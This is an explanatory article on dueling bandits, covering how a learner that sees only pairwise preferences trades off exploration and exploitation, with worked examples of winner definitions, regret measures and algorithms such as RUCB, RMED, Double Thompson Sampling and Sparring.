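# Exploration and exploitation when learning from preferences with dueling bandits

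## Choosing options while still learning which are preferred

A dueling bandit is a learning system that shows a person two options at a time, finds out which one the person prefers, and uses the answers to choose what to show next. The options may be search rankings, film recommendations or the gaits of a powered exoskeleton. People can say which of two such options they prefer far more easily than they can put a number on either. Yue and Joachims (2009) named the problem in *Interactively Optimizing Information Retrieval Systems as a Dueling Bandits Problem*, while working on search engines. The word "bandit" comes from an older problem about gambling machines.

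Learning while in use is difficult because the system must use the same query both to give the user good results and to determine which results are good.

### The ordinary bandit and the duel

A gambler faces a row of slot machines ("one-armed bandits"), each with its own average payout, which the gambler doesn't know. Each pull gives a noisy payout from one machine and no information about the others. *Preference-based Online Learning with Dueling Bandits* (Busa-Fekete, Hüllermeier and El Mesaoudi-Paul, 2018) describes the gambler's problem as a compromise between exploitation, which means playing what has paid well so far, and exploration, which means trying machines whose average payout is still uncertain. A gambler who only exploits may never return to the best machine if it pays nothing on its first pull and another machine pays something, while one who only explores keeps playing machines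 that are clearly bad. Regret is the total amount lost by not playing the best machine from the start.

In the dueling version, the learner picks two options in each round and receives a single bit indicating which one won, instead of a numerical reward for either. The bit is noisy, so the worse option sometimes wins.

*Advancements in Dueling Bandits*, by Sui, Zoghi and colleagues, gives an example with six options, A to F, of which A is the best. If the learner shows B and E, it finds out only which of those two the user prefers. But the user's loss depends on how much they would have preferred A, which was not shown. The learner therefore does not directly observe the loss it is trying to minimise, unlike the gambler, who learns from the same payout they are trying to maximise.

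### Two search rankings in one list

Search engines collect plenty of clicks, but clicks are a bad absolute measure of quality because people tend to click on the higher results whether or not they are relevant. Interleaving avoids this problem by mixing two rankings into one list and comparing how many clicks each ranking's results get.

*Harnessing the Power of Interleaving and Counterfactual Evaluation for Airbnb Search Ranking* (Zhang, Gao and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of the version that Airbnb runs. It builds on "team-draft" interleaving, which takes results from the two rankings in turn. Suppose the first ranking orders the listings a, b, c, d, e and the second orders them b, c, a, f, g. A coin flip decides that the first ranking leads. Its top listing is a and the second ranking's is b, so both enter the list in that order, each credited to its own ranking. The next unused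 listing is c for both, so c goes in with no credit to either. Then come d for the first ranking and f for the second. The user sees a, b, c, d, f, which looks like any other page of results, and a booking of f counts for the second ranking. The coin flip gives both rankings an equal chance of getting the better slot.

Airbnb uses interleaving because its users travel about twice a year, so an ordinary A/B test, which gives each user only one of the two rankings, takes weeks. In the company's own account of its system, Zhang and colleagues report that interleaving reaches similar statistical power with about a fiftieth of the traffic. Airbnb still runs A/B tests and uses interleaving to choose the candidates for them. The original team-draft procedure is also still in use. *Continuous Online Evaluation of Recommendation Strategies in Social Science Academic Search* (2026) describes using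 it to compare five recommender systems in all ten possible pairs.

Neither of these is a dueling bandit, because the experimenters decide which systems to compare. If they test every pair, the two worst systems are shown to users as often as any other pair. Yue and Joachims instead let an algorithm choose each pair based on the outcomes of earlier duels, while trying to avoid showing users clearly bad results. *The K-armed Dueling Bandits Problem*, by Yue, Broder and colleagues, gives the example of a company installing an intranet search engine for a new customer. The product comes with several ranking methods, and the engine must learn from employees' clicks which one best suits the customer's documents, while the employees are using it to do their work.

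### From hidden quality to the chance of winning

The preference probability of a pair is the chance that one option beats the other in a single duel. In Sui and colleagues' example, A beats B with probability 0.53 and F with probability 0.61. Edges this small take many duels to detect. If an option wins with probability 0.5 + Δ, its edge Δ equals two standard errors after roughly 1/Δ² duels, which is around 80 duels for A against F and around 1,100 for A against B.

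Six options make fifteen pairs, and learning each pair from scratch at that price is expensive. The usual economy is to assume that every option has a utility, a hidden number for its quality, and that the preference probability depends only on the difference between two utilities. The Bradley-Terry model makes this precise with the logistic function:

$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(u_i - u_j)}}$$

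When the utility gap is 1, the better option wins $1/(1+e^{-1})$, or about 73%, of duels. A gap of 0 gives 50%, a gap of 2 gives 88% and a gap of 3 gives 95%, so each further increase in the gap raises the win rate by less. Yue and colleagues write the same model as a ratio, $\mu_i/(\mu_i+\mu_j)$, where each $\mu$ is $e$ raised to the option's utility.

Only the difference between utilities enters the formula, so adding ten to every utility changes nothing, and a single utility means nothing by itself. The model also gives the odds for duels that nobody has run. If A stands 1 above B and B stands 1 above C, then A must beat C 88% of the time. This makes the assumption useful but also risky, since real preferences can run in a circle, which no set of utilities can reproduce.

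The logistic curve is also a modeling choice, and Yue and Joachims allow a family of S-shaped curves in its place. Yue and colleagues describe a Gaussian model, in which each option's perceived quality varies around its mean with variance 1. In that model, a gap of 1 gives the better option about a 76% chance of winning a comparison.

### The second option does the exploring

A dueling learner may compare an option with itself, which is how it stops experimenting. In search, this means showing one ranking without mixing in results from another. If that ranking is the best one, the user loses nothing.

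The learner also gains no information from comparing an option with itself, because an option beats itself with probability one half whatever its quality. (Under Airbnb's rule there would be no result at all, because every listing would be common to both lists and no booking would earn credit.) Busa-Fekete and colleagues describe a learner that makes this comparison as abstaining from further information and committing fully to one option.

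A gambler who settles on one slot machine still sees a payout on every pull, and can eventually tell from the payouts if the machine was a mistake. A dueling learner that settles on one option compares it with itself, which gives no information. To learn anything, it has to compare that option with a different one, which is worse if the first option really is the best. The learner therefore explores through its choice of the second option. Sui and colleagues find that many algorithms choose a reference option that looks good, then an exploratory option to test against it.

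Active learning is easy to confuse with this problem because an active learner also chooses its own questions. But its goal is to learn an accurate model from few labels, so it is penalized for each label it uses and not for asking about poor options. Busa-Fekete and colleagues make the same distinction between regret, which depends on which options the learner compares, and sample complexity, which counts every duel equally until the learner stops and names its answer.

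Of the six options, E and F are the two worst, and E beats F only 53% of the time. Someone who wants a complete ranking must run the thousand-odd duels needed to separate them. A live search engine should hardly ever run those duels, since each one shows a user the two worst rankings to settle a question that doesn't affect what the engine ought to show. Yue and colleagues make this objection to the most efficient earlier algorithms for finding a maximum by noisy comparisons, which compare elements far from the top too often.

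Stanford's course materials *Machine Learning from Human Preferences* distinguish reducing uncertainty to learn preferences accurately from managing uncertainty to make good decisions now. Which problem a designer faces depends largely on who is looking at the options. A paid annotator loses little by reading two bad drafts, but a customer who needs a good draft is poorly served by them. The two problems overlap in some dueling algorithms, which explore first and then commit permanently. Because each duel adds a bounded amount of regret, limiting the number of exploratory duels also limits the regret.

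### Two things to explore at once

Everything so far assumes a short list of existing options, but often there is no such list. For example, a robot has to produce movements before anyone can compare them, and it may not yet be able to produce the good ones.

A policy is the rule a system uses to pick its actions, often with some randomness, and a trajectory is the sequence of states and actions that results from following it. Wirth, Akrour and colleagues (2017) point out in *A Survey of Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods* that an ordinary reinforcement learner, which receives numerical rewards, has to explore the space of policies, while a learner working from preferences also has to explore the space of utilities. This means it must find out what the person wants as well as what it can do.

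One of their examples is a robot arm that learns to hand a bottle to someone who may be sitting or running. If the arm has only ever made fast handovers, a thousand comparisons between them will rank them well but won't show whether people would prefer a slow one. If it has instead practised every kind of handover but asked only three questions, it can make the right movement but can't identify which one that is.

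The learner must reduce its uncertainty about how the options it has already seen rank, and about options it has not yet seen or produced. We call this the dual exploration problem, though the phrase is not an established term. Wirth and colleagues address the same issue by asking whether an algorithm uses one exploration method for both purposes or a separate method for each.

The two uncertainties also affect each other, so resolving them one after the other can fail. The learner uses its current estimate of utility to decide what to produce, and it gets verdicts only on what it has produced. If a few unlucky early verdicts make slow handovers look bad, the robot stops making them and gets no further verdicts that could correct the error.

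A robot can often generate trajectories by itself, whereas each comparison takes up a person's time. Even a trajectory that nobody judges can improve the robot's knowledge of how its arm moves. Many of the algorithms in the survey ignore this difference in human effort. Some researchers have treated every policy as one option and run a dueling bandit over policies, but Wirth and colleagues note that the learner then needs new comparisons for each pair of policies, which requires a great many questions.

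### Directed and undirected exploration

Undirected exploration comes only from randomness in the choice of actions. The simplest example is the ε-greedy rule, under which the learner usually chooses the option that looks best but, with a small probability ε, chooses one at random. With ε at 10%, a tenth of all rounds go to random options, including ones the learner has already tried many times and found to be bad. Directed exploration uses an estimate of uncertainty to choose options that the learner can still learn something from. Most methods in the survey by Wirth and colleagues use undirected exploration of the environment and assume that this will also explore the person's preferences well enough.

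A directed method needs to track epistemic uncertainty, which comes from lack of data and which more comparisons can reduce. If ranking A has won two of its three duels against ranking B, its true chance of winning could easily be 50% or 80%, and a few hundred more duels would show which is closer. More duels can't reduce the randomness of the raters' own answers. If A has won 5,300 of 10,000 duels, the preference probability is known to within about a percentage point, but the next user is still almost as likely to pick B as A. Yue and Joachims interpret the preference probability in search as the fraction of users who prefer one ranking, so some of this randomness reflects differences between users rather than inconsistency.

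It is easy to confuse how unpredictable a duel's outcome is with how much the learner can still learn from it. A learner that picks the duels whose outcomes are hardest to predict will keep comparing two nearly equal options forever, because those outcomes stay unpredictable however much it knows.

An upper confidence bound accounts for uncertainty about each option's value by adding to its estimate a margin that shrinks as the option gets more trials. The learner picks the option with the highest total. In the standard formula for the ordinary bandit, which the Stanford materials give, the margin is $\sqrt{2\ln t / n}$ after $t$ rounds, $n$ of them spent on that option. If, after 100 rounds, one option has averaged 0.6 over 90 trials and another has averaged 0.4 over 10, the margins are 0.32 and 0.96 and the totals are 0.92 and 1.36. The learner therefore tries the second option despite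 its lower average. If that average stays at 0.4, the learner returns to the first option after about 25 more trials of the second.

Thompson sampling gets a similar effect through randomness. The learner keeps a probability distribution over how good each option might be, draws one set of values from it, and picks the option with the highest value. In the same example, with payouts of 0 or 1 and no prior opinion, the draws for the well-tried option cluster around 0.6 while those for the other scatter widely, so the less-tried option is picked in roughly one round in ten. The ε-greedy rule above also explores in a tenth of its rounds, but it keeps that rate fixed and spreads those rounds over all the options, whereas Thompson sampling explores less as evidence against the weaker option builds up. Its exploration is therefore directed, even though it looks random, because the amount of randomness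 depends on the learner's uncertainty.

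## Defining the best option and the cost of a poor choice

Upper confidence bounds and Thompson sampling both steer a learner towards options that might be the best. On a row of slot machines, the best option is simply the machine with the highest average payout. Duels show only how often each option beats each of the others, and the same win rates can favour different options depending on how the designer combines them. Before choosing an algorithm, the designer therefore has to define the best option and decide how heavily to penalise a poor one when it appears in a duel.

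### Four definitions of the winner

One option "beats" another if it has a better than even chance of winning a duel between them. A Condorcet winner beats every other option, but some sets of options don't contain one. A Copeland winner beats the largest number of other options. A Borda winner has the highest chance of winning a duel against an opponent drawn at random. Copeland and Borda winners always exist, although several options may tie.

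*Contextual Dueling Bandits* (Dudík, Hofmann and colleagues, 2015) introduced the von Neumann winner, a lottery over the options. Such a lottery always exists, and an option drawn from it has at least an even chance of beating any opponent.

Suppose A beats each of B, C and D 51% of the time, B beats each of C and D 90% of the time, and C and D tie.

| Option | against A | against B | against C | against D | Options beaten | Average win rate |
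|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.51 | 3 | 0.51 |
| B | 0.49 | – | 0.90 | 0.90 | 2 | 0.76 |
| C | 0.49 | 0.10 | – | 0.50 | 0 | 0.36 |
| D | 0.49 | 0.10 | 0.50 | – | 0 | 0.36 |

A is the Condorcet winner, so it is also the Copeland winner, and the von Neumann lottery always picks it. But B is the Borda winner by a wide margin.

These numbers could come from a population in which 51% of users rank A first, 49% rank it last, and nine in ten prefer B to both C and D. A is the majority's favourite, and B comes first or second for nine in ten users. Sui and colleagues criticise the Borda winner because it can differ from an option that beats all the others. B's Borda lead also comes entirely from its comparisons with C and D. If those two options are removed, A wins 51 to 49. Still, giving everyone A would give almost half of these users the option they like least, so B looks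 like the better choice for a product that has to suit everybody.

The two definitions also require very different amounts of exploration. An edge of 0.01 takes about 10,000 duels to detect, and A has three such edges. Detecting that B's average win rate is higher than A's takes only about thirty duels per option against random opponents.

A designer who fits a Bradley-Terry model to the results also makes this choice, perhaps without noticing. If every pair has duelled equally often, the best-fitting utilities rank the options by total wins, which puts B first. If nearly all the duels are between A and B, the model puts A first. A learner that concentrates its duels on the leading options can therefore change which option its model ranks first.

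### When preferences run in a circle

Busa-Fekete and colleagues give an example with three options in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each with probability 0.6, so there is no Condorcet winner. Each option beats one other and wins half its duels on average, so all three tie under both the Copeland and Borda definitions. If a service breaks the tie by always showing A, 60% of users would prefer C.

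The von Neumann winner here is an even mixture of the three. Against A, the mixture is equally likely to draw A, B or C, which win with probability 50%, 40% and 60%, so it wins 50% of the time. The same is true against B and C. Any uneven mixture loses to at least one of the three.

We can prove that such a mixture always exists by treating the duel as a game in which two players each pick an option in secret and the duel decides who wins. By von Neumann's minimax theorem, each player has a mixture that secures at least the value of the game, whatever the opponent does. The game is the same for both players, so its value is an even chance of winning.

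Majority preferences can be circular even if each user's preferences are consistent. If a third of users rank the options A, B, C, another third rank them B, C, A and the rest rank them C, A, B, then two-thirds prefer A to B, two-thirds prefer B to C and two-thirds prefer C to A. If the learner can tell the three groups apart, it can give each group its favourite. Dudík and colleagues extend their definition to this case by comparing policies, which choose an option using what the learner knows about the user.

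Researchers have also checked how often a Condorcet winner exists among search rankers. They drew random subsets from the 136 rankers that come with a Microsoft dataset and simulated the clicks of users looking for general information on a broad topic. The share of subsets with a Condorcet winner fell rapidly as the subsets grew. In more than a million preference tables from this source, the von Neumann winner never mixed more than five rankers and usually consisted of one or three. It included at least one Copeland winner over 99.9% of the time. For search, the choice between the von Neumann and Copeland definitions may therefore rarely matter much, although this evidence comes from simulated clicks.

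The definitions differ more when the list contains duplicates. If the circle above gains a second copy of C, B now beats two options and its average win rate rises to 53%, while A's falls to 47% and C's stays at 50%. B becomes both the Copeland winner and the Borda winner, although nobody's preferences have changed. The von Neumann lottery still gives a third of its weight to A and a third to B, and splits C's third between the two copies. This is a strong advantage when a system generates its own options and may produce the same one many times. The lottery's practical drawback is that the service has to keep several options running and show different ones to different users.

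### Strong, weak and average regret

When there is a best option, the regret of a duel depends on that option's edge over each of the two options being compared. The edge is the best option's win rate against the other option minus one half, and its edge over itself is zero. Busa-Fekete and colleagues define strong regret as the larger of the two edges, weak regret as the smaller, and average regret as their mean.

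A is the best option in the table above, so a duel of A against C has edges of 0 and 0.01. The strong regret is 0.01, the weak regret is 0 and the average regret is 0.005. These names vary between papers. Some call the average regret "strong" because, like the strong regret here, it is zero only when both options in the duel are the best one. Sui and colleagues add the two edges instead of averaging them.

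*Dueling Bandits With Weak Regret* (2017) uses weak regret for a food-delivery app that recommends restaurants. If the user's favourite is one of the two restaurants on the screen, the user orders from it and loses nothing by seeing the other. Average or strong regret fits interleaved search better, because results from both rankings share one page and a poor ranking pushes good results down even if the other ranking is excellent.

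The choice of regret measure affects how long exploration should continue. Under weak regret, a learner that has found the best option can keep it in one slot and test other options in the second slot forever without adding regret. Under average or strong regret, every such test adds regret, so the learner must eventually stop testing or test less often. Busa-Fekete and colleagues list guarantees for one algorithm, Winner Stays, that show this difference. Its weak regret stays below a fixed limit however long it runs, while the limit on its strong regret grows with the logarithm of the number of rounds.

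All three measures depend only on how the options compare with the best one, so they can fail to reflect large differences among the rest. In the table, showing B twice and showing C against D both have a regret of 0.01 on every measure, even though 90% of users prefer B to either C or D. Low regret is therefore a poor guide to user satisfaction in this example.

Regret also needs a different reference point when no Condorcet winner exists. *Copeland Dueling Bandits* (2015) scores each option by the fraction of the other options it beats, and defines the regret of a duel as twice the best score minus the scores of the two options shown. In the table, A scores 1, B scores 2/3, and C and D score 0. The regret is then 1 for a duel of A against C, 2/3 for showing B twice, and 2 for a duel of C against D. This measure does separate B from C and D, but it ignores margins, so A's 51% wins count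 as much as B's 90% wins.

### Assumptions that save duels

Many algorithms need fewer duels because they assume that preferences follow a pattern. The basic assumption is a total order, in which the options stand in a line and each beats all those below it. Strong stochastic transitivity adds a minimum for the edges between distant options, and the stochastic triangle inequality adds a maximum. If A beats B and B beats C, the two conditions together are

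$$\max(\Delta_{AB}, \Delta_{BC}) \le \Delta_{AC} \le \Delta_{AB} + \Delta_{BC}$$

A Bradley-Terry model satisfies both conditions. If A, B and C are spaced 1 apart in utility, A's edge over B and B's edge over C are each 0.23. A's edge over C is 0.38, which is larger than either of those edges but smaller than their sum, 0.46.

Transitivity lets a learner draw conclusions about pairs it has never compared. If B has clearly beaten C, and A then beats B, A must also beat C, so the learner can discard C without testing it against A. The triangle inequality helps most when the goal is a full ranking. According to Busa-Fekete and colleagues, a learner that assumes only strong transitivity can find a nearly best option among K in a number of duels proportional to K, but a nearly correct ranking can take a number proportional to K². If the triangle inequality also holds, a number proportional to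 K log K is enough for the ranking. For 100 options, K² is 10,000 and K log K is about 460, before multiplying by constants that depend on the accuracy required.

Preferences in the four-option table violate strong transitivity. B's edge over C is 0.40, so strong transitivity would require A's edge over C to be at least 0.40, but it is only 0.01. A Bradley-Terry model fitted only to the results of A against B and B against C would predict that A beats C 90% of the time, while the actual rate is 51%.

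Sui and colleagues describe a relaxed form of transitivity, in which the edge over the more distant option only has to reach the required size after being multiplied by a constant γ. When γ is 1, this is strong transitivity. The preferences in the table satisfy the relaxed form only if γ is at least 40. One early algorithm works under this assumption, but the upper bound on its regret grows with γ⁷, and 40⁷ is about 160 billion. The algorithm might still perform well on such preferences, but the bound would be too loose to be useful to the designer.

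If the top options beat each other in a cycle, there is no Condorcet winner to find. *Copeland Dueling Bandit Problem* (2016) points out that an algorithm built to search for one may not find a Copeland winner either. To rule out an option as the Condorcet winner, the algorithm only has to show that it loses to one other option, which doesn't establish how many others it beats.

The Borda winner is defined even when the options have no consistent ranking. The learner can duel each option against random opponents and count each win as a reward of 1, which turns the problem into an ordinary bandit problem. In a live service, however, half of the options users see would then be chosen at random.

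### Live users and paid raters

A live service whose users see both options should normally minimise regret. It should use weak regret if users can ignore the worse option, and average regret if they cannot.

How much such a service should explore depends on how long it will run. Suppose that only two options remain and the better one wins 60% of duels. By a standard probability bound, the chance that the worse one is ahead after n duels is at most $e^{-0.02n}$. If the service will run for T rounds, the learner can explore until this bound falls to 1/T and then commit to the leader. A mistake could add up to T rounds of regret, but its probability is at most 1/T, so the expected loss from mistakes stays small. This takes about 350 duels with 1,000 rounds, a third of the total. With a million rounds it takes about 700, less than a thousandth of the total, so a service that will run a thousand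 times longer should explore only about twice as much.

When paid raters make the comparisons and none are deployed, the learner should instead minimise the chance that its final recommendation is poor. Busa-Fekete and colleagues distinguish two versions of this goal. The designer can fix the required confidence and minimise the number of comparisons, or fix the number of comparisons, as with a label budget, and minimise the chance of error. If 5,000 labels are already paid for, the learner has no reason to start exploiting after 700, and it should never compare an option with itself. It should use each label on the pair that will most improve the final choice, even if both options are mediocre.

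A designer may also accept an option that is only nearly the best. Busa-Fekete and colleagues give one definition that accepts any option whose chance of beating the best option is at most a tolerance ε below even. With ε at 0.02, C qualifies in the four-option table because it loses to A by only 0.01, although B beats it 90% of the time. They also describe a stricter definition for a knockout-tournament algorithm, which only A and B meet because it requires an option's chance of winning to be at most ε below even against every other option.

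Some research on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains language models on people's comparisons, measures regret for only one side of the duel. *Provably Efficient Regularized Online RLHF with Generalized Bilinear Preferences* (Lee, Hong and colleagues, 2026) studies a learner that controls two competing policies. Regret includes only the first policy's shortfall, because that is the policy a developer would deploy. Apart from a penalty added to keep the policies stable, the shortfall is one half minus the policy's win rate against the opponent most likely to beat it. In the three-option circle, a policy that always produces A has a shortfall of 0.1, because C beats it 60% of the time, and the even mixture has none. Unlike weak regret, which depends on the better of the two options, this measure always depends on the first policy. The second policy can therefore explore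 as widely as is useful, but the first still has to be good from early on.

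## Choosing which two options to compare from a short list

Suppose a designer has a fixed list of five or fifty options, wants to find the Condorcet winner, and measures average regret. In each round, an algorithm picks a first option and an opponent for it. Most of the algorithms below choose a first option that could still be the best. They differ more in how they choose the opponent and how they decide that further testing is no longer worthwhile.

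### Interleaved Filter: explore, then commit

Interleaved Filter, the algorithm that Yue and colleagues proposed for the intranet search engine, finishes exploring before it starts exploiting. It takes one option as a reference and duels it against each of the others, permanently dropping any that the reference clearly beats. If an option clearly beats the reference, the algorithm drops the reference and makes the winner the new one. Exploration ends when one option remains or the time for exploring runs out.

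The algorithm assumes a total order and strong transitivity, so it can drop options without testing them against the eventual winner. If it starts with B as the reference, drops C, and then replaces B with A, it finishes with A even if C beats A.

The algorithm uses the planned number of rounds, T, to set the threshold for "clearly". A longer run needs stronger evidence because a wrong commitment adds regret over more rounds. The algorithm's expected regret is at most proportional to K log T / Δ, where K is the number of options and Δ is the best option's edge over its closest rival. Yue and colleagues describe this as optimal up to a constant factor.

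But designers often don't know T and have to guess it. Zoghi, Whiteson and colleagues (2013), in *Relative Upper Confidence Bound for the K-Armed Dueling Bandit Problem*, point out that if the guess is too high, the algorithm explores more than it needs to, and if it is too low, the algorithm runs out of time and has to start again. Doubling T at each restart raises the regret bound from log T to (log T)².

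### Relative Upper Confidence Bound

Zoghi and colleagues designed Relative Upper Confidence Bound (RUCB) to run indefinitely. It applies the upper confidence bound to pairs. If options i and j have met n times, the optimistic chance that i beats j in round t is

$$u_{ij} = \frac{\text{wins of } i \text{ over } j}{n} + \sqrt{\frac{\alpha \ln t}{n}}$$

The exploration constant α controls the width of the margin. The RUCB experiments used 0.51, whereas the standard formula for the ordinary bandit uses 2, so RUCB's margins were about half as wide.

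RUCB first looks for a champion, which is any option with an optimistic chance of at least one half against every other option. If several qualify, it picks one at random. It then picks the challenger with the highest optimistic chance of beating the champion. The champion can also be chosen as the challenger, with its chance against itself set at exactly one half, so RUCB compares it with itself only when no other option's optimistic chance of beating it is above one half.

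Suppose A has beaten B in 12 of 20 duels and C in 7 of 10, and B has beaten C in 5 of 8. The next round is the 39th. All three options still qualify as champion because the confidence margins are wide. If RUCB picks A, B's optimistic chance of beating A is 0.40 + √(0.51 × ln 39 / 20), or 0.71, and C's is 0.30 + √(0.51 × ln 39 / 10), or 0.73.

| Possible opponent for A | Win rate against A | Optimistic chance after 38 duels | Optimistic chance after 760 duels |
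|---|---|---|---|
| B | 0.40 | 0.71 | 0.49 |
| C | 0.30 | 0.73 | 0.43 |
| A itself | – | 0.50 | 0.50 |

B has the better record against A, but RUCB tries C because its record is less certain, with only ten duels to B's twenty. With twenty times the data at the same win rates, the optimistic chances of B and C both fall below one half. RUCB then compares A with itself, and B and C no longer qualify as champion. With a constant of 2, B's optimistic chance would still be 0.58, and RUCB would continue testing.

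RUCB never completely stops exploring, because ln t keeps rising while B's record stays the same. If B's win rate stays at 40%, its optimistic chance climbs back to one half around round 2,550, and RUCB tests it again. From then on, B gets roughly 117 more duels against A each time the total number of rounds grows tenfold. C has already had so many duels, given its low win rate, that RUCB doesn't test it again until around round 6.5 million.

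Zoghi and colleagues proved that RUCB's regret grows with the logarithm of the number of rounds whenever a Condorcet winner exists, even if preferences are not transitive. RUCB can pair two inferior options only while the gap between its optimistic and pessimistic estimates for that pair is at least as wide as the best option's edge over one of them. Each duel between them narrows the gap, which limits how often RUCB can pair them. The 2013 proof adds up these limits over all pairs, so the bound grows with K². In the conference version of the paper, which has the same title, Zoghi, Whiteson and colleagues (2014) reduced it to K log t.

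The theory gives little support for the constant of 0.51, though, so anyone who uses it is relying on the experiments. The 2013 guarantee applies only after an initial period in which the margins may be unreliable. For 64 options and a 10% chance of failure, the formula gives a period of about 123,000 rounds if α is 1, and about 10³¹⁶ rounds if α is 0.51.

### Why exploration can't stop

As in the earlier example with two remaining options, the number of duels needed to rule out B grows with the logarithm of the length of the run, T. If B were A's equal, it would win 40% of n duels with a probability of roughly $e^{-0.020n}$. This probability falls to 1/T after about 50 ln T duels.

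The 0.020 is the Kullback-Leibler divergence between win rates of 0.4 and 0.5. It measures how quickly duels distinguish one rate from the other:

$$d(p, q) = p \ln\frac{p}{q} + (1-p)\ln\frac{1-p}{1-q}$$

When q is one half and the edge Δ is small, this is about 2Δ².

Komiyama, Honda and colleagues (2015), in *Regret Lower Bound and Optimal Algorithm in Dueling Bandit Problem*, turned this reasoning into a lower bound. It covers every algorithm whose regret grows more slowly than any power of T on all preference tables with a Condorcet winner. Over a long run, each inferior option i must satisfy

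$$\sum_{j \text{ beats } i} N_{ij}\, d(p_{ij}, \tfrac{1}{2}) \gtrsim \ln T$$

where $N_{ij}$ is the expected number of duels between i and j, and $p_{ij}$ is i's chance of winning one. To prove this, they alter the table so that i narrowly beats every option that used to beat it. The algorithm must show i nearly all the time under the altered table and hardly ever under the original, so it needs enough duels to tell the two tables apart. Only duels against better options count towards the total, but evidence from several of them adds up.

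In the three-option example, the bound requires about 114 duels of A against B and 28 of A against C for every tenfold increase in rounds. These duels add about 8.5 to the average regret. RUCB's 117 duels for B are close to the minimum of about 114.

The bound describes long runs, and a short run may not have room for the duels it requires. Researchers often use a table comparing six ranking functions from the search engine of the ArXiv preprint server, in which the best function has edges of 0.04 to 0.11 over the others. In a run of a million rounds, ruling out all five rivals takes about 11,000 duels, or around 1% of the run. For a thousand rounds, the same formula gives about 5,500, which is more than the whole run. A service with so few queries probably can't identify the best of these functions reliably.

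Komiyama and colleagues also found that the bound stays the same for algorithms designed only for options with a total order. Ruling out cyclic preferences therefore doesn't reduce the leading term of regret over a long run. The result doesn't cover stronger assumptions, such as Bradley-Terry utilities.

A learner can do better if it gets scores as well as duels. Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Fusing Reward and Dueling Feedback in Stochastic Bandits*, study a learner that in every round receives a score for one option and the result of one duel. They show that it should rule out each inferior option through whichever kind of feedback adds less regret for that option. If one kind adds no regret, the learner can do all its exploring there, and its total regret stops growing with T.

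### Relative Minimum Empirical Divergence

Komiyama and colleagues built their algorithm, Relative Minimum Empirical Divergence (RMED), from the sum in the lower bound. For each option, RMED takes every opponent that has won at least half of its duels against that option, multiplies the number of those duels by the divergence between the observed win rate and one half, and adds up the results. A high total $I$ is strong evidence that the option isn't the Condorcet winner, and RMED treats $e^{-I}$ as the likelihood that it is.

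After the 38 duels in the example, A's total is 0 because it has a winning record against both other options. B's total is 20 × 0.020, or 0.40. C has a losing record against both A and B, and its total is 1.08. The likelihoods for A, B and C are 1, 0.67 and 0.34.

RMED gives an option a turn as first option if its total exceeds the lowest total by no more than a set limit, which is ln t plus a small allowance for the length of the list. At t = 39, ln t is 3.7, so all three options get a turn. With twenty times the data, B's total rises to 8.1 and C's to 21.5, but the limit rises only to 7.5, using the allowance from the researchers' experiments. B and C drop out, and A duels itself until ln t has risen enough to bring B back.

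The simplest version, RMED1, usually picks the current favourite as the opponent. If the favourite has a losing record against the first option, RMED1 instead picks the option with the best record against the first option.

However, comparing an inferior option with something other than the favourite can sometimes rule it out with less total regret. Komiyama and colleagues give an example with four options. One beats each of the others 60% of the time, and the other three form a cycle in which each beats the next 90% of the time. A duel between an inferior option and the winner adds 0.05 to the regret, while a duel between it and the rival that usually beats it adds 0.10. But the second duel supplies about 18 times as much evidence, so ruling out the option this way adds about a ninth as much regret in total.

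A second version, RMED2, estimates which opponent can rule out each option with the least regret, and occasionally compares the option with the current favourite in case the estimate is wrong. The researchers proved that a simplified version of RMED2, which needs to know T in advance, matches the lower bound including its constant factor. They believe RMED2 itself is optimal but didn't prove it. RMED1 also matches the bound when the best option is the least-regret opponent for every other option, as it is for the six ArXiv functions.

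### Double Thompson Sampling

Thompson sampling needs changes to work for duels, because a learner could get stuck comparing the wrong option with itself. Wu and Liu (2016) address this in *Double Thompson Sampling for Dueling Bandits* by making two independent sets of random draws.

In the first set of draws, the algorithm samples a plausible win rate for every pair, based on the pair's record so far. The option that beats the most others at these rates becomes the first option, with ties broken at random. The algorithm then samples each other option's chance of beating the first one again, and picks the option with the highest value as the opponent. The first option's own value is fixed at one half, so it duels itself if all the other values are lower.

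After the 38 duels in the example, Double Thompson Sampling picks A first in about 75% of rounds. In those rounds, B's fresh draw exceeds one half 19% of the time, C's does 11% of the time, and neither does about 72% of the time. The algorithm therefore already compares A with itself in more than half of all rounds, while RUCB never does at this stage. B is still tested regularly, but after 760 duels its draw against A exceeds one half only about once in 30,000 rounds.

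Alongside the draws, the algorithm uses two filters based on confidence bounds. Before picking the first option, it removes options that are very unlikely to be Copeland winners. It then removes any opponent that has already clearly beaten the first option, since another duel between them would provide little new information.

Wu and Liu justify the first filter with an extreme case. A beats every other option 50.1% of the time, while B loses narrowly to A but beats all the rest every time. B beats more options than A in most draws, so without the filter B could stay in first place for a very long time. Even with the filter and a constant of 0.51, the algorithm needs at least eight million duels between A and B to exclude B. It isn't obvious that users would benefit, and Wu and Liu say the Borda winner may be more suitable here. The filter rarely removed anything in their experiments.

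The algorithm looks for Copeland winners, so it doesn't require a Condorcet winner. Its regret, measured in Copeland scores, grows at most in proportion to K² log T. When a Condorcet winner exists, the bound improves to K log T + K² log log T. Although log log T grows very slowly, the K² factor can make the second term larger than the first. With 100 options and a million rounds, the second term is about 26,000 and the first about 1,400, ignoring constant factors. The proofs assume that no two options are exactly tied, which rules out duplicates.

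### Sparring: two ordinary learners

*Reducing Dueling Bandits to Cardinal Bandits* (Ailon, Karnin and Joachims, 2014) introduces Sparring, a method that runs two ordinary bandit algorithms unchanged. Each algorithm picks one of the two options to compare. The one whose option wins the duel receives a reward of 1, and the other receives 0. Each algorithm explores in its own way, and exploitation begins when both have settled on the same option.

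Ailon and colleagues couldn't prove a regret bound for Sparring in the usual setting, where preferences stay fixed. They conjecture that its regret is close to the combined regret of the two learners. A proof is difficult because ordinary bandit algorithms are designed for options whose average rewards stay the same, but in Sparring each option's average reward depends on what the other learner chooses.

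Suppose A beats B 60% of the time and B beats C 62.5% of the time. While the right learner is trying C, the left learner sees B win 62.5% of its duels. If the right learner then moves to A, the left learner sees A win only 50%. The left learner's averages now favour B, although A is better. The researchers suggest that this could leave both learners stuck on inferior options. They also describe an opposite effect, where the more often one learner plays the best option, the more stable the other learner's rewards become.

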